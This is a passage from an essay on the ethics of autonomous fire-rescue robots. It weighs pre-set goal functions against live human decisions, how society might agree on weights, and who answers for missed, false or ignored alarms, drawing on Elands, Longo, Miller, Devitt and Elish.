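| Prohibitions plus weighted goals | No option is permitted, so the robot reports | No option is permitted, so the robot needs an instruction for this case |

With a good link, a person has enough time to answer, as the earlier calculation showed. The commander may weigh the two lives no better than the goal function does, but may know that a crew is on the floor below. The goal function can only rank the options the robot has generated.

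The veto in TNO's 2019 scheme is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because anyone who intervenes against the machine's plan is accountable for disregarding the limits set in advance and may have to justify this to the judicial authorities. The article describes no similar duty for a commander who approves a bad plan. With a minute to decide, many commanders would probably approve. A brigade that wants commanders to make a real decision should ask for reasons for both approvals and vetoes, or for neither.

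When the robot has no link, the white paper's approach of leaving it more autonomy isn't enough by itself to settle whom it should carry. The brigade could store incident command's criteria in the robot before the mission. The robot would then still be carrying out a human decision, but nobody would be checking whether the criteria suit this particular fire.

Van Diggelen and colleagues note that people who make decisions before a mission have more time for moral thought but know less about the situation than people who make them during it. They recommend settling as much as possible beforehand and using the link for last-minute adjustments. For rescue, this means that the brigade decides on criteria and a default action in advance, and the robot carries out the default unless a person answers in time with a different one.

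The choice is hardest when the link is good but there is very little time. If a commander has 20 seconds and has only just seen the message, a carefully chosen default may well be better than a guess, but the evidence for this is thin. In the hospital simulation described earlier, an agent that decided everything by fairly simple rules complied with the guidelines no better than a person working alone.

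Handing the choice to a person during the mission is better when the robot encounters facts that nobody foresaw. In the earlier example of the sparking cable, a goal function without a term for the ventilator would give cutting the cable a high score. For missions without a communication link, a directive could at least state when it no longer applies, for example if the robot finds a person connected to any machine. The robot would then take only actions that people can undo later.

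### Whose weights, and can they express what people value?

Publishing a goal function would let outsiders examine it, including the NGOs, international partners and courts that Elands and colleagues mention. Residents could debate priorities a year before a fire, which casualties in a burning building can't do. This is a strong argument for deciding in advance, and it applies equally to the criteria incident command uses.

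Agreeing on the weights is harder. In *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019), TNO's Leon Kester and N. M. Aliman expect society to write and keep updating its goal functions. They also cite research on automated vehicles that found substantial cultural differences in moral preferences. According to *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (2019), nobody had yet specified how to combine goal functions across a whole society.

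The method of combining them can determine who is rescued. Suppose 60% of residents want survival to have a weight of 0.5 and 40% want 0.9. In a vote between the two, 0.5 wins and the robot takes B. The average of all the residents' weights is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66

which is above the turning point of 0.64, so the robot takes A. Both methods sound democratic.

Elands and colleagues (2023) would give the task to a team that includes lawyers, ethicists, users, engineers and NGOs, all with a mandate to decide. The government would probably choose the members, and the team would revise its decisions as experience and public values changed. Elands and colleagues acknowledge that no institution yet exists to judge whether such a team represents everyone it should.

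A popular function may still lack legitimacy. Longo distinguishes public acceptance, people's willingness to tolerate a technology, from public legitimacy, which requires a justification to everyone affected, including those who object. A fire brigade could win acceptance by showing films of successful rescues. Legitimacy would also require it to explain to badly injured people why a weight of 0.7 means they are helped last.

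Miller (2025), a philosopher who writes about autonomous weapons, doubts that numbers can capture moral principles. On this view, a machine can respond only to measurable substitutes, such as a uniform of a certain colour in place of "enemy combatant". Miller sees no reliable correlation between such substitutes and moral properties, and expects that machines will never find one. Adjusting the weights therefore wouldn't help, because the machine would still be weighing the substitutes.

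The objection is serious for terms like "innocent" or "proportionate", but weaker in triage, where rescuers already rely on visible signs. Longo describes a drone system that sets priorities by major bleeding, the ability to walk, consciousness and signs of life. The system has a separate category for people who may be dead, because nobody can ethically declare a person dead from a distance. But even simple signs are hard to measure. In another study that Longo cites, a drone's heart rate estimates were off by 14.3 beats per minute overall, and a third of the recordings gave no usable result. In the example above, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a drop in A's survival score from 9 to 7.9 would reverse the choice.

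Goal functions can also leave out how a result comes about. *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* warns that scoring only the final state could be unsafe. A robot that lifts B, puts B down again and then rescues A may reach the same final state as one that takes A at once, but most people would find the first sequence crueller. The paper suggests that people rate whole sequences of events, for instance by watching them as a film or in virtual reality. A brigade could use this method to ask residents about its criteria.

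### Who answers for a missed, false or ignored alarm?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm but nobody seems to deserve the blame. According to Longo, this can happen because the designers can say that they built only an early version, the testers that it met the requirements, the managers that they relied on experts, and the operators that the machine acted on its own. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci later distinguished four problems: nobody can fairly be blamed, nobody can explain the decision to others, the public gets no explanation from its institutions, and nobody is aware, able or motivated enough to prevent the harm.

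Miller replies that there need not be a gap in moral responsibility. People who deploy a machine when they know, or should know, that its behaviour is unpredictable are responsible for the harm that results. Preventing the machine from learning during a mission makes it more predictable. Its designers, manufacturers and operators share responsibility for the harm, which Miller calls joint responsibility. In Miller's example of a drone strike, a soldier reports a man who seems to be laying a bomb, analysts confirm this from video, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. Each is responsible for their own contribution and, jointly with the others, for the death. If the law or an organisation's rules give a necessary duty to no one, Miller would redesign people's roles so that someone has it.

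For a robot's alarms, those duties could look like this:

| Failure | Who should normally answer for it | When others should answer too |
|---|---|---|
| Missed alarm | The people who tested the detector and those who accepted its miss rate | The operator saw the problem and did nothing |
| False alarm that delays a rescue | The people who set the threshold | The brigade knew about frequent false alarms and changed nothing |
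| Ignored alarm | The operator, if they had the time, information and authority to respond | The workload or earlier false alarms made it likely that someone would ignore a real one |

Devitt puts more emphasis on a single person. Devitt argues that particular people must be answerable for acts of war, so a commander should sign the directive and take responsibility for what the machine does under it. This makes it harder for people to shift blame to one another, but the commander could then be blamed for a faulty sensor. Devitt's conditions limit this risk, because a commander who receives only part of the relevant information cannot be fully responsible. Longo's solution is a table of roles in which engineers answer for showing uncertainty honestly, operators for monitoring and intervening, commanders for objectives and acceptable risks, and the organisation for training and procedures.

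An ignored alarm is the failure most likely to put the operator in a "moral crumple zone". The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish named it after the part of a car that gives way in a crash to protect the passengers. The operator takes the blame, which protects the manufacturer and the organisation. If 21 of every 22 alarms are false, an operator will eventually dismiss a real one, and the log will record that a person dismissed it. Devitt calls someone in this position a "cooked apple", a sane and well-intentioned person who has lost awareness and the ability to act because the system has reduced their role. Unlike a "bad apple", who knowingly breaks the rules, this person is not responsible.

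The remedy is to match responsibility to what people could know and do. Longo recommends that logs record the reasons available to operators at the time, as well as what they decided. An investigator could then see, for example, that an alarm was the fortieth that hour and came without a picture. Deciding in advance also helps, because it moves part of the responsibility to people who had months to think. It is less certain that this will relieve commanders of moral pressure, as Elands and colleagues hope. In research cited by Longo, remote operators felt they had failed morally even though they had broken no rule and nobody held them responsible.

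People who are relieved of hard choices may also lose the ability to make them, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling. Practical judgement develops through repeated contact with difficult cases, so a commander whose robots settle every conflict by formula may not know what to do when the formula fails. Handing problems over during the mission gives people more practice in making these choices, but if the robot always points out the problem, they get little practice in noticing problems themselves.

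Training can replace some of the lost experience. Devitt's commanders would spend many hours in simulation before signing a directive, and could face more dilemmas there than in years of real missions. But a simulated death doesn't affect people as much as a real one, and rehearsing the same scenarios could teach them to expect only those. Brigades could include exercises in which the robot has the wrong default or fails to report a casualty, and check whether the commander notices.
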